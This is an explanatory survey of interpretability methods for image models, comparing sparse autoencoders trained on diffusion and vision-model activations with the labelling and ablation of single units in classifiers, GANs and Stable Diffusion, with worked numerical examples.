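# Sparse autoencoders for diffusion and vision models, compared with the dissection of single units

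## Image models, their activations and two ways of reading them

A neural network that recognises or generates images computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, that are not designed to be readable. Interpretability research tries to find out which numbers, or which mixtures of them, correspond to things a person would name, such as a dog's ear, brickwork or a watercolour style. The older method for image models takes the network's units one at a time, labels each by what it responds to, and switches it on or off to see what changes. The newer method trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites the numbers as a sum of a few learned directions called features. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) present their work as the first to use SAEs to interpret text-to-image diffusion models, which generate pictures from written prompts.

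### Vision encoders

A vision encoder turns an image into vectors that other software can use for classification, search or segmentation. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a vector called a token. A stack of layers then processes the tokens. Self-attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (small fully connected networks) work on each token separately. Each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

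In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training pulls together the vectors of the N matching pairs and pushes apart those of the N² − N mismatched ones. This places images and sentences in a shared space, so a user can classify pictures by comparing them with typed class names. CLIP equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

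Captions shape what CLIP represents but have no direct influence on Meta's DINOv2. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) point out in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate what an image contains, so they trained the model on 142 million images without any text. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The researchers also mask some patches from the student, which learns to match the teacher's output at those patches. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

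### From noise and a prompt to an image

A diffusion model is trained on images to which a program has added a known amount of random noise, and it learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the model predicts, and runs the model again on the result. Each pass is called a denoising step, or timestep. Older versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, typically need about 50 steps, according to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026).

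Doing this on raw pixels is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress images, then ran the diffusion in the compressed space. (This autoencoder has nothing to do with the sparse kind.) In the Stable Diffusion version, an image of 256 × 256 pixels shrinks to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The training loss is the average of

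$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2,$$

where ε is the noise that went in, z_t the noisy compressed image at step t, c the encoded prompt and ε_θ the network's guess. Once the last step is done, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns it into a sequence of vectors. In Stable Diffusion this is typically CLIP's own text encoder, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. Cross-attention layers then connect text and image. Every image position produces a query vector, and every piece of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer computes

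$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d}\right)V,$$

which means that each position scores its query against all the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and receives the weighted average of the values. A position where a cat is taking shape can draw mostly on the word "cat".

On its own this tends to follow the prompt too loosely. The usual fix is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They blanked out the condition at random during training, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At generation time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler uses

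$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

With w = 0 this is plain generation. Raising w exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, at a cost in variety.

The double pass affects both reading and editing the network, because every step produces two sets of activations. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, stored both sets for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but concentrated on the prompted pass, hypothesizing that text guidance makes its activations easier for a human to interpret. Surkov and colleagues found that applying the same edit to both passes partly cancelled it out. The formula suggests why. If an edit shifts both predictions by δ, the guided prediction moves by (1+w)δ − wδ, which equals δ, while everything the prompt contributes is multiplied by 1+w. They therefore add the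 change in the prompted pass and subtract it in the other, which by the same rough calculation moves the result by (1+2w)δ.

### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and distilled models

The denoising network comes in two designs. The first, the U-Net, was dominant around 2023, according to *oboro* (2025). A U-Net has a down path that shrinks the grid in stages, a low-resolution middle section called the bottleneck, and an up path that enlarges the grid again. At some stages, convolutional blocks, which combine neighbouring positions, alternate with transformer blocks, which contain self-attention, cross-attention and MLP layers. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), described by Podell, English and colleagues in *SDXL* (2023), has a U-Net three times larger than its predecessors', mainly because of added attention blocks and a second text encoder. In the fast version that Surkov and colleagues studied,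 11 transformer blocks take in the prompt.

A diffusion transformer processes the image at the same resolution in every block, unlike a U-Net. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the compressed image into patches and treated them as tokens, as a vision transformer does. With patches of 2 × 2, the 32 × 32 grid becomes 256 tokens, which pass through 28 blocks as vectors of 1,152 numbers in their largest model. Their models took a class label instead of a prompt, and later designs added text. One of these, MMDiT, keeps separate weights for image and text but lets the two attend jointly, as *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via $\mu$P* (2025) explains. Because the blocks of a diffusion transformer are uniform, it is less clear in advance where a researcher should look than in a U-Net, whose blocks can be told apart by resolution.

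Either design can be distilled into a model that needs only one to four steps. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) started a student network from pretrained weights and trained it on two signals. One comes from a discriminator network trained to distinguish the student's images from real ones, and the other from a frozen teacher model, which supplies denoised targets for the student to match. The student generates images without classifier-free guidance. SDXL Turbo is the distilled version of SDXL, and *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) reduced Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, to four steps.

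One-step models are convenient to interpret because there is only one pass to record, but they are a little unrepresentative. Tinaz and colleagues object that these models leave out how an image develops over time, which is much of what makes diffusion interesting.

### Activations, units and steering

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces at one image position and, in a diffusion model, at one denoising step. In SDXL Turbo, each block that Surkov and colleagues examined produces a 16 × 16 grid of activations per step, and each activation has 1,280 numbers. A model with many steps produces a series of activations at each position, which *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) treats as a single trajectory.

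The hookpoint is the place in the network where a researcher records and changes activations. For their U-Nets, all three groups chose the update that a transformer block makes, which is its output minus its input. This separates what the block contributed from what was already in the residual stream.

A unit, or neuron, is one channel of the network as trained, a single coordinate read on its own. A direction is more general. It is any fixed mixture of coordinates, and a unit is the special case where all the weight falls on one of them. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction during generation:

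$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f.$$

Here a is the activation at position (i, j), f is the direction, and A sets the strength at each position, so an edit can cover the whole picture or only one corner. The direction can come from an SAE. Subtracting the average activation for one kind of image from the average for another also gives a direction, which is dense.

Individual coordinates are more worth studying in some parts of a model than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the embeddings' individual coordinates have no special significance. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream. Inside an MLP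 layer, however, the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual units.

Comparisons of units with features often have to take the two from different places. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the block's update, but for the rival method they used the neurons of the ten MLP layers inside each block, 51,200 neurons in all. The features and neurons act on the same picture but come from different vectors.

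### Why one unit can mean several things

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Vision models have some monosemantic units. Elhage and colleagues cite the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and say that such neurons seem much rarer in large language models. Many units in vision models are also polysemantic, and a label such as "dog" on such a unit describes at best part of what it responds to.

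The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that fits three colours into two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart.

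This code is hard to read one unit at a time. The first unit rises for red and falls for both green and blue. The second rises for green, falls for blue and stays at zero for red. The three directions separate the colors. Pure green sets the units to (−1/2, √3/2). The dot product of that pair with green's direction is 1, and with red's and blue's it is −1/2, so replacing negative values with zero leaves only green.

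Using fewer units than colours causes errors when colours are mixed. When red and green are both fully on, the same rule returns each at half strength, which the literature calls interference. If all three colours can occur together, different mixtures can set the units to the same values. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give (1/3, 0), so no later layer could tell them apart. If at most two colours occur together, each setting of the units corresponds to exactly one mixture. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored concepts are present in any one input.

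Elhage and colleagues observed small networks learning to do this. They gave a network two units and five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Real layers have room for far more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. But these were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

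Polysemantic units are also weaker evidence for superposition than they might seem. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two as related but distinct, with superposition a possible cause of some polysemantic units. A layer could have polysemantic units even if it holds no more concepts than units, because its concepts lie at an angle to the axes. Rotating the axes would then be enough to separate the concepts. If the layer holds more concepts than units, no rotation can separate them all, and describing them requires more directions than there are units.

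### Naming the units or learning new directions

The first approach names each of the network's own units, as network dissection does for classifiers and GAN dissection does for an earlier family of image generators. It needs no extra training, and every unit it names exists in the model. The second approach trains an SAE to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. This can separate concepts that share units, but the results also depend on how the SAE was trained.

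The choice between sparse autoencoders and single-unit dissection depends partly on readability and control. A part of the model, whether a single unit or an autoencoder feature, is readable if a person can say what it responds to and the description holds up on new images. It gives control if changing it changes the intended thing in the picture and little else.

Coverage is how much of the model's representation the labelled units or the dictionary captures. The units together make up the whole activation, but many of them may never get an accurate label. A dictionary only approximates the activation, so some of the activation is missing even if every feature has a label. This gap is large enough to affect practice. Tinaz and colleagues edit images by adding feature directions to the original activation, because the SAE reconstructs it imperfectly.

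## Labelling single units and switching them on and off

Researchers once named units by hand, looking at the images that activated a unit most and writing down what they had in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) automated this for convolutional classifiers, the standard image models of the time. Each unit in such a network produces one number at every position of a coarse grid, so its response to an image is itself a small image, called an activation map. Network dissection treats that map as an outline of something in the image and finds the named concept it outlines best.

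### Scoring a unit against a list of concepts

The method needs images in which the concepts are already outlined. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of its labels are assigned to individual pixels.

For each unit k, the program runs all the images through the network and finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It enlarges every activation map to the size of its image and keeps the pixels at or above that level. This gives a yes-or-no mask, M_k(x), for each image x. The program then compares the unit's masks with the labelled masks L_c(x) for a concept c, using intersection over union (IoU):

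$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The numerator is the number of pixels that both masks cover, and the denominator is the number that at least one of them covers. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the researchers label the unit with the one that has the highest IoU. To rate a layer, they count the concepts that have at least one detector and call this number unique detectors.

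In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, or ten million pixels in all, so a unit's mask covers about 50,000 pixels. Lamps cover 40,000 pixels, and 15,000 of those fall inside the mask. The union is 50,000 + 40,000 − 15,000 = 75,000, and the IoU is 0.20, five times the cutoff. Ceilings cover 900,000 pixels, of which 30,000 fall inside the mask, so the union is 920,000 and the IoU is 0.033. The unit is therefore labelled a lamp detector, even though twice as much of its mask lies on ceilings.

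This results from the fixed threshold. Since the mask always covers roughly 0.5 percent of the pixels, a concept that fills more than about an eighth of them cannot reach the cutoff of 0.04, even if the whole mask falls inside it. The exact limit varies because the sums run only over images that carry labels of the same category. The cutoff is also a convention. Bau and colleagues report that moving it changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

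They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier that they trained to recognise scenes, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels as descriptions of the patches that activated the unit most strongly, and 91 percent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Both comparisons leave out the units on which human raters had not agreed, about a quarter of the last layer and two-fifths of the first.

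The detectors that emerged depended on the training task. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, after removing the fully connected layers above it, produced many more unique detectors, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. Bau and colleagues could not tell whether AlexNet was unable to separate more concepts or did not need more for its task.

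### The rotation experiment

Labelling units makes sense only if units are more interpretable than other directions in the layer. Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation to the activations, so that each of the 256 new coordinates was a mixture of the old ones, and dissected the new coordinates as if they were units. The number of unique detectors declined as the rotation grew, and a full rotation reduced it by 80 percent.

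The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, since a later layer can undo the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed that a network can learn from it about as well. After they retrained AlexNet's top layers, accuracy was 51.7 percent on rotated activations and 51.9 percent on unrotated ones, up from 50.3 percent before retraining. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene classifier and ten times on an object classifier. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene classifier lost more because it had started with more.

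So the units of these layers line up with concepts, even though the network could have done its job equally well if they didn't. This fits the argument that an activation function acting on each coordinate separately encourages such alignment. But the alignment can be fragile. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each layer's activations, significantly reduced the number of detectors. The researchers guessed that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

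The experiment does not show how single units compare with directions found by deliberate search. A random direction in 256 dimensions nearly always mixes many units, so it is a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single units for five concepts with the best of the randomly rotated coordinates, and the units mostly did better, but those coordinates were still random. *Net2Vec* (2018) treats it as already demonstrated that several filters (each filter computes one unit) encode a concept better together than one does alone, and sets out to measure how. This is consistent with the rotation result, because units can outperform random mixtures and still do worse than learned ones. A rotation also cannot test for superposition, because it only replaces 256 axes with 256 others.

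*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of labelling units. Even the best units on display reached an IoU of only 30 percent, and in ResNet, supposedly the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units exceeded 4 percent for any concept. The threshold partly explains these low scores. In the invented example, a unit whose entire mask fell on ceilings would score under 6 percent. It is harder to explain why up to 37 ResNet units can share the label "airplane", which the paper also reports. If 37 units match one concept, the label does not identify what any particular one of them contributes.

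The strongest objection is that a unit's match with a concept is only a correlation. Removing an "airplane" unit might not affect the network's ability to recognise airplanes. Earlier work had found that removing units selective for one class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing others, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) then examined this question for classifiers. The test is more direct in an image generator, because one can switch the units off and look at the picture.

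### Removing trees and adding doors

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) labelled single units and switched them on and off in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator and turns a random vector into an image in a single pass. They used Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens.

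Generated images have no hand-drawn outlines, so the researchers used a segmentation model, a network that assigns a class to each pixel, to produce them. The model could label 336 kinds of object, 29 object parts and 25 materials. The researchers also replaced the fixed 0.5 percent threshold with a separate one for each pair of unit and concept, chosen to make the unit's mask most informative about where the concept was.

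One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours and shapes, seen from different viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of them. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units in one layer matched sofas. Units that matched objects were most common in layers 4 to 7 of the 14 convolutional layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the last few mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

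Then came the interventions. Let r be the output of a layer, U a set of its units, and f the rest of the generator, which turns r into an image. Ablation forces the units in U to zero. Insertion forces them to a constant k, their average activation at places where the concept is present. Every other unit, written r_rest below, keeps its value:

$$x_a = f(0,\, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\, r_{\text{rest}}).$$

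The average causal effect of the units on concept c is the difference in how much of c the segmentation model finds:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)].$$

Here s_c marks the pixels that belong to c, and the average is over random images and positions. If trees covered 12 percent of the pixels after insertion and 2 percent after ablation, the effect would be 0.10. The researchers also divide the effect by the share of pixels that the concept normally occupies, to compare rare objects with common ones. With a normal share of 5 percent, the normalized effect in this example would be 2.

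Objects tend to depend on several units at once, so Bau and colleagues searched for sets of units. There are too many possible sets of 20 units out of 512 to test each one. They therefore gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention applies to it, and optimised all the coefficients together by gradient descent to increase the causal effect. A penalty on the size of the coefficients favoured small sets. They then kept the 20 units with the highest coefficients. The coefficients started from the IoU scores, so labelling provided a first guess about which units were causal, and the optimisation corrected it.

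Switching off tree units in the church generator removed trees from the images but left the buildings intact, and switching off more of these units removed more trees. The same set of units worked for every image. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units was enough to remove most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers hypothesize that a generator can leave out an object only if it has learned that the object is optional. Its training images showed few, if any, conference rooms without chairs.

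Insertion depended even more on context. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to the same fixed values at a single position in layer 4 in church scenes. A door appeared when the position was on a building, most readily where there was already a window or some brickwork, but nothing happened in the sky or on a tree. The door's size, orientation and style suited the wall around it. They traced the change through the later layers and found that its effect increased until layer 12 and was larger near buildings than near sky or trees. They could not say how the later layers suppress a misplaced door.

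This complicates the idea of a "door unit", because whether switching on the 20 units produces a door also depends on the rest of the network. That is partly good for someone editing a picture, since the door comes out looking right. But it also means that an average causal effect can hide a mixture of large effects in some places and none in others.

### Switching off the faulty units

Bau and colleagues also used the method to reduce visible flaws in generated images. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they looked at the ten images that activated it most, out of a sample of 1,000, and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units associated with flaws. They switched off all 20 and measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. The FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random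 units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent when random units were switched off.

The random control is strong evidence that these particular units were involved in the flaws. But the FID test used 10,000 images on which the faulty units were highly active, so it measured improvement in the worst cases and is little evidence about the generator's typical output. The choice of units was also subjective. When the researchers ranked units automatically, by the FID of the images that activated each one most, the worst 20 included only 10 of the 20 they had picked by hand.

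### Labels from any list of words

Dissection can only identify concepts that its segmentation model has classes for. One unit in a living-room generator reliably responded to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some images, but it received no label because the model had no class for them. In older GANs, distorted images of bedrooms also led the segmentation model to detect sky and ground indoors.

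Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human descriptions for the 512 units of one living-room layer. Five to nine people described each unit, and for 201 units at least half of them used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of those 201 units a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels as accurate. The method was therefore very precise, but it missed 47 units that people could label. For the other 311 units, about 60 percent of the layer, people did not agree on a word. Some of these units may respond to something real that is difficult to name in a word or two, and others may be polysemantic.

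People shown the 20 images that most activated one unit called it a sofa unit, but the segmentation model, using 1,000 images, found that it responded mostly to ceilings. A label can therefore fit the images that activate a unit most strongly without describing what the unit responds to in general.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applied one framework to classifiers and generators, and for classifiers too it replaced hand-drawn outlines with the output of a segmentation model. This saved labour but kept the vocabulary of concepts fixed. Compositional explanations, as *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes them, extend that vocabulary with logical combinations of concepts. The search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, joins them to others, and keeps the best combinations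 at each length. Combinations are still scored by IoU against masks, so the method can't use a concept that has no mask.

CLIP made the masks unnecessary because it represents images and text in a shared space. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word, which gives each word a profile of scores across the images. A unit's profile is its average activation on each image. The method labels the unit with the word whose profile best matches the unit's, using a similarity measure that gives most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The method could label five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

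Such labels are hard to check because nobody knows the correct label for a hidden unit. Oikarinen and Weng therefore tested on a classifier's output units, whose correct labels are the class names. They gave CLIP-Dissect and network dissection the same images and concepts, and compared them on the 267 classes of a scene classifier that Broden also covers. CLIP-Dissect named 58 percent of these output units exactly, against 44 percent for network dissection. For hidden units they relied on human judgement, and on average rated the description a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

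CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation over the image, which discards the location of the activation, so a unit for wheels and a unit for roads may look alike if the two usually appear together. It also sometimes labels a unit with a higher-level concept than the one the unit represents. Because it always picks the best-matching word, even for a unit with no clear meaning, a separate test is needed to determine which labels are credible.

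*DEXTER* (2025) also does without a fixed set of test images. It searches for a prompt, made of words from CLIP's vocabulary, that leads Stable Diffusion to generate an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron of a classifier. The prompt then describes what the neuron responds to. None of these methods is limited to single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers any scalar function of the network's input, including a channel, a direction or an SAE feature, so the same tests can score labels for all of them.

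### Diffusion models: neurons for a cat

Work on individual neurons in diffusion models started from a particular image or subject and looked for the parts of the network responsible for it, instead of labelling all the units in a layer. *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) described "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The name is misleading, because these are single weights used to compute keys and values in the attention layers. The weights are fixed across all images, so they have no activation map to label.

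The task was to make the model draw a specific subject, such as the user's own cat, from a handful of photographs. Liu and colleagues took a loss L that is low when the model reproduces the subject and still draws other members of its category normally. Shrinking a weight θ slightly lowers this loss when

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0.$$

The algorithm adds up this product at several points as the weights shrink, then sets to zero the neurons whose total passes a threshold. The cat then appears when the prompt contains its identifier. Switching these neurons off therefore produces the subject, whereas switching off the tree units removed trees.

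For one subject, the set made up 1.32 percent of the weights in the attention layers, and for four subjects 7.01 percent. In one layer, the sets for a cat and a wooden pot had only 2.42 percent of their weights in common, and switching off both sets let the model draw the two together. These results show that the network has small sets of weights whose deletion gives a desired picture. Liu and colleagues also take them as evidence that the model encodes subjects separately, but that seems a less safe conclusion. The model may never have seen this cat, and the procedure selects weights by how much their removal helps to fit the photographs, which makes it a very compact form of fine-tuning. The results therefore don't establish that those weights represented the cat beforehand.

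### Neurons behind memorised images

Research on memorisation again looks at individual neurons. For some prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces a near-copy of a training image, whatever noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible, using 500 prompts known to trigger this copying. They searched only the layers that compute the values in cross-attention, in the down path and the middle of the U-Net, after finding that blocking value layers in the up path had little effect.

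Their measure of memorisation needs only one denoising step. With an ordinary prompt, the model's first prediction depends heavily on the starting noise. With a memorised prompt, the predictions from different starting points resemble each other because they all lead to the same image. The search first switches off neurons whose activation on the prompt is more than five standard deviations from their mean, then lowers this threshold until the similarity between predictions falls to a normal level. If these outliers are not enough, it also switches off the most active neurons in each layer. It then switches neurons back on, first by whole layers and then one at a time, and discards from the candidates any whose return does not bring back the memorised image.

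This left a median of 4 neurons for prompts that reproduced a training image exactly, and a single neuron for 28 prompts. Switching them off cut the similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, as scored by a copy-detection model. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. With the identified neurons off, the images still matched their prompts about as well as before. Switching off as many as 750 of these neurons did not significantly reduce image quality on ordinary prompts.

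Other prompts reproduced only the template of a training image, such as a phone case with varying designs. The median for these prompts was 21 neurons, and about a third of the prompts involved 50 or more. Some neurons were involved in many prompts. Two in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17 percent of the exact copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that a similar search could find neurons for whole concepts, such as violence or nudity.

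It is tempting to conclude that the picture is stored in four neurons, but Hintersdorf and colleagues say themselves that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. Even the claim about triggers is in dispute. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) supports localisation, though of a more collective kind. Different subsets of memorised prompts led it to highly similar sets of neurons, and pruning them reduced copying in Stable Diffusion 2.0 as well. (This sits awkwardly with the report by Hintersdorf and colleagues that they could not find any properly memorised prompts in version 2.)

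*Finding DoRI* (2025) argues that pruning methods do not remove memorised images, at least without harming the model's output in general. The inputs that trigger a given image are spread widely through the space of text embeddings, and two of them can produce the same image with quite different activations inside the network. Different pruning methods also identify different weights for the same image. If this is right, switching off a memorisation neuron stops some inputs from producing the image but not others. The random control in *Finding NeMo* still shows that those neurons matter for the prompts tested, but a test that uses only the original prompt cannot show whether other inputs still produce the image.

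### Single channels in newer models

*DreamReader* (2026) describes interpretability research on diffusion models as fragmented, with much of it aimed at isolated components such as individual cross-attention heads. Some results cover single neurons and channels in recent models. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found MLP neurons generally less interpretable than SAE features, although a few neurons scored exceptionally high. Those few responded to continuous image areas with a fixed meaning, much like the table unit in the dining-room GAN.

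*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) studies diffusion transformers, in which a few channels have activations far larger than the rest. It transplants the largest of these activations, within a chosen region, from the generation of one image into that of another. The second image moves towards the first one's prompt while keeping much of its own content, and the result is a coherent scene rather than a blend of pixels. As in the door experiment, values are inserted, but here they come from an actual image and can carry whatever that image contains. The transplant therefore shows that these channels matter a great deal, but not that any one of them has a meaning of its own.

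## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from image activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from a large sample of activations. Training uses no labels, so a researcher has to find out afterwards what each direction in the dictionary stands for.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. From an activation a of d numbers, the encoder computes a code s of n numbers, one for each feature. The decoder turns the code into an approximation â of the original:

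$$s = \sigma\big(W(a-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f_i.$$

W holds one row of weights per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and the function σ sets most of the code to zero. The vector f_i is the decoder direction of feature i, and the n directions make up the dictionary. An ordinary autoencoder has a code shorter than its input, which forces it to compress. An SAE's code is longer (Tinaz and colleagues used 5,120 features for activations of 1,280 numbers), so without a limit on the number of active entries, the SAE could copy its input.

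Early SAEs for language models set this limit with a penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use such a model as their baseline, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. A simpler rule keeps a fixed number of features active and drops the penalty.

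### A worked example

For example, a layer with two units could have a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors with no offsets and keeps only the feature with the highest score.

The activation (1.2, 1.6) scores 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 on the three features. The autoencoder keeps only the third, which has the highest score, and multiplying its direction (0.6, 0.8) by 2.0 reconstructs the activation exactly. Someone examining the layer one unit at a time would find two active units and no sign that they belong to one concept.

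The activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 1.5, 0.5 and 1.3 on the three features. The SAE keeps only the first feature, which has the highest score, and reconstructs the activation as (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.25, which is 10 percent of the activation's squared length of 2.5.

Allowing a second feature raises the error to 36 percent. The first and third features now stay on, with scores of 1.5 and 1.3, and their directions scaled by those scores add up to (2.28, 1.04). The two directions overlap, and both scores include the part they share. The encoder therefore needs its own weights. With weights of (1, −0.75) for the first feature and (0, 1.25) for the third, the scores would be 1.125 and 0.625, and the reconstruction would be exact. But two features are always enough to rebuild a layer of two non-negative units, so an exact reconstruction would no longer be evidence that the dictionary had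 found anything.

The usual score for a whole dataset is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|a-\hat a\|^2}{\sum \|a-\bar a\|^2},$$

where ā is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score zero. If the two activations above were the whole dataset, the one-feature SAE would miss only 4 percent of their combined squared length, but its explained variance would be 62 percent, because the score gives no credit for the average.

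Explained variance also counts all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4, a language model, with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero.

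### Forcing the code to be sparse

The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of active features, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature of strength 2, along a direction of length one. Training minimises (2 − s)² + λs, where s is the estimated strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at s = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the autoencoder estimates the strength as 1.8.

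An SAE can also halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of the code and doubling every decoder direction. To prevent this, researchers usually hold every decoder direction at length one, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*. Gao and colleagues rescale the directions after each training step, even for SAEs without an L1 penalty. Unit length also makes a feature's value in the code equal to the length of the vector it adds, so a researcher can compare the values of different features.

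TopK, the rule in the worked example, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only the reconstruction error, without the sparsity penalty that causes shrinkage. The researcher also chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues both used TopK for their diffusion models.

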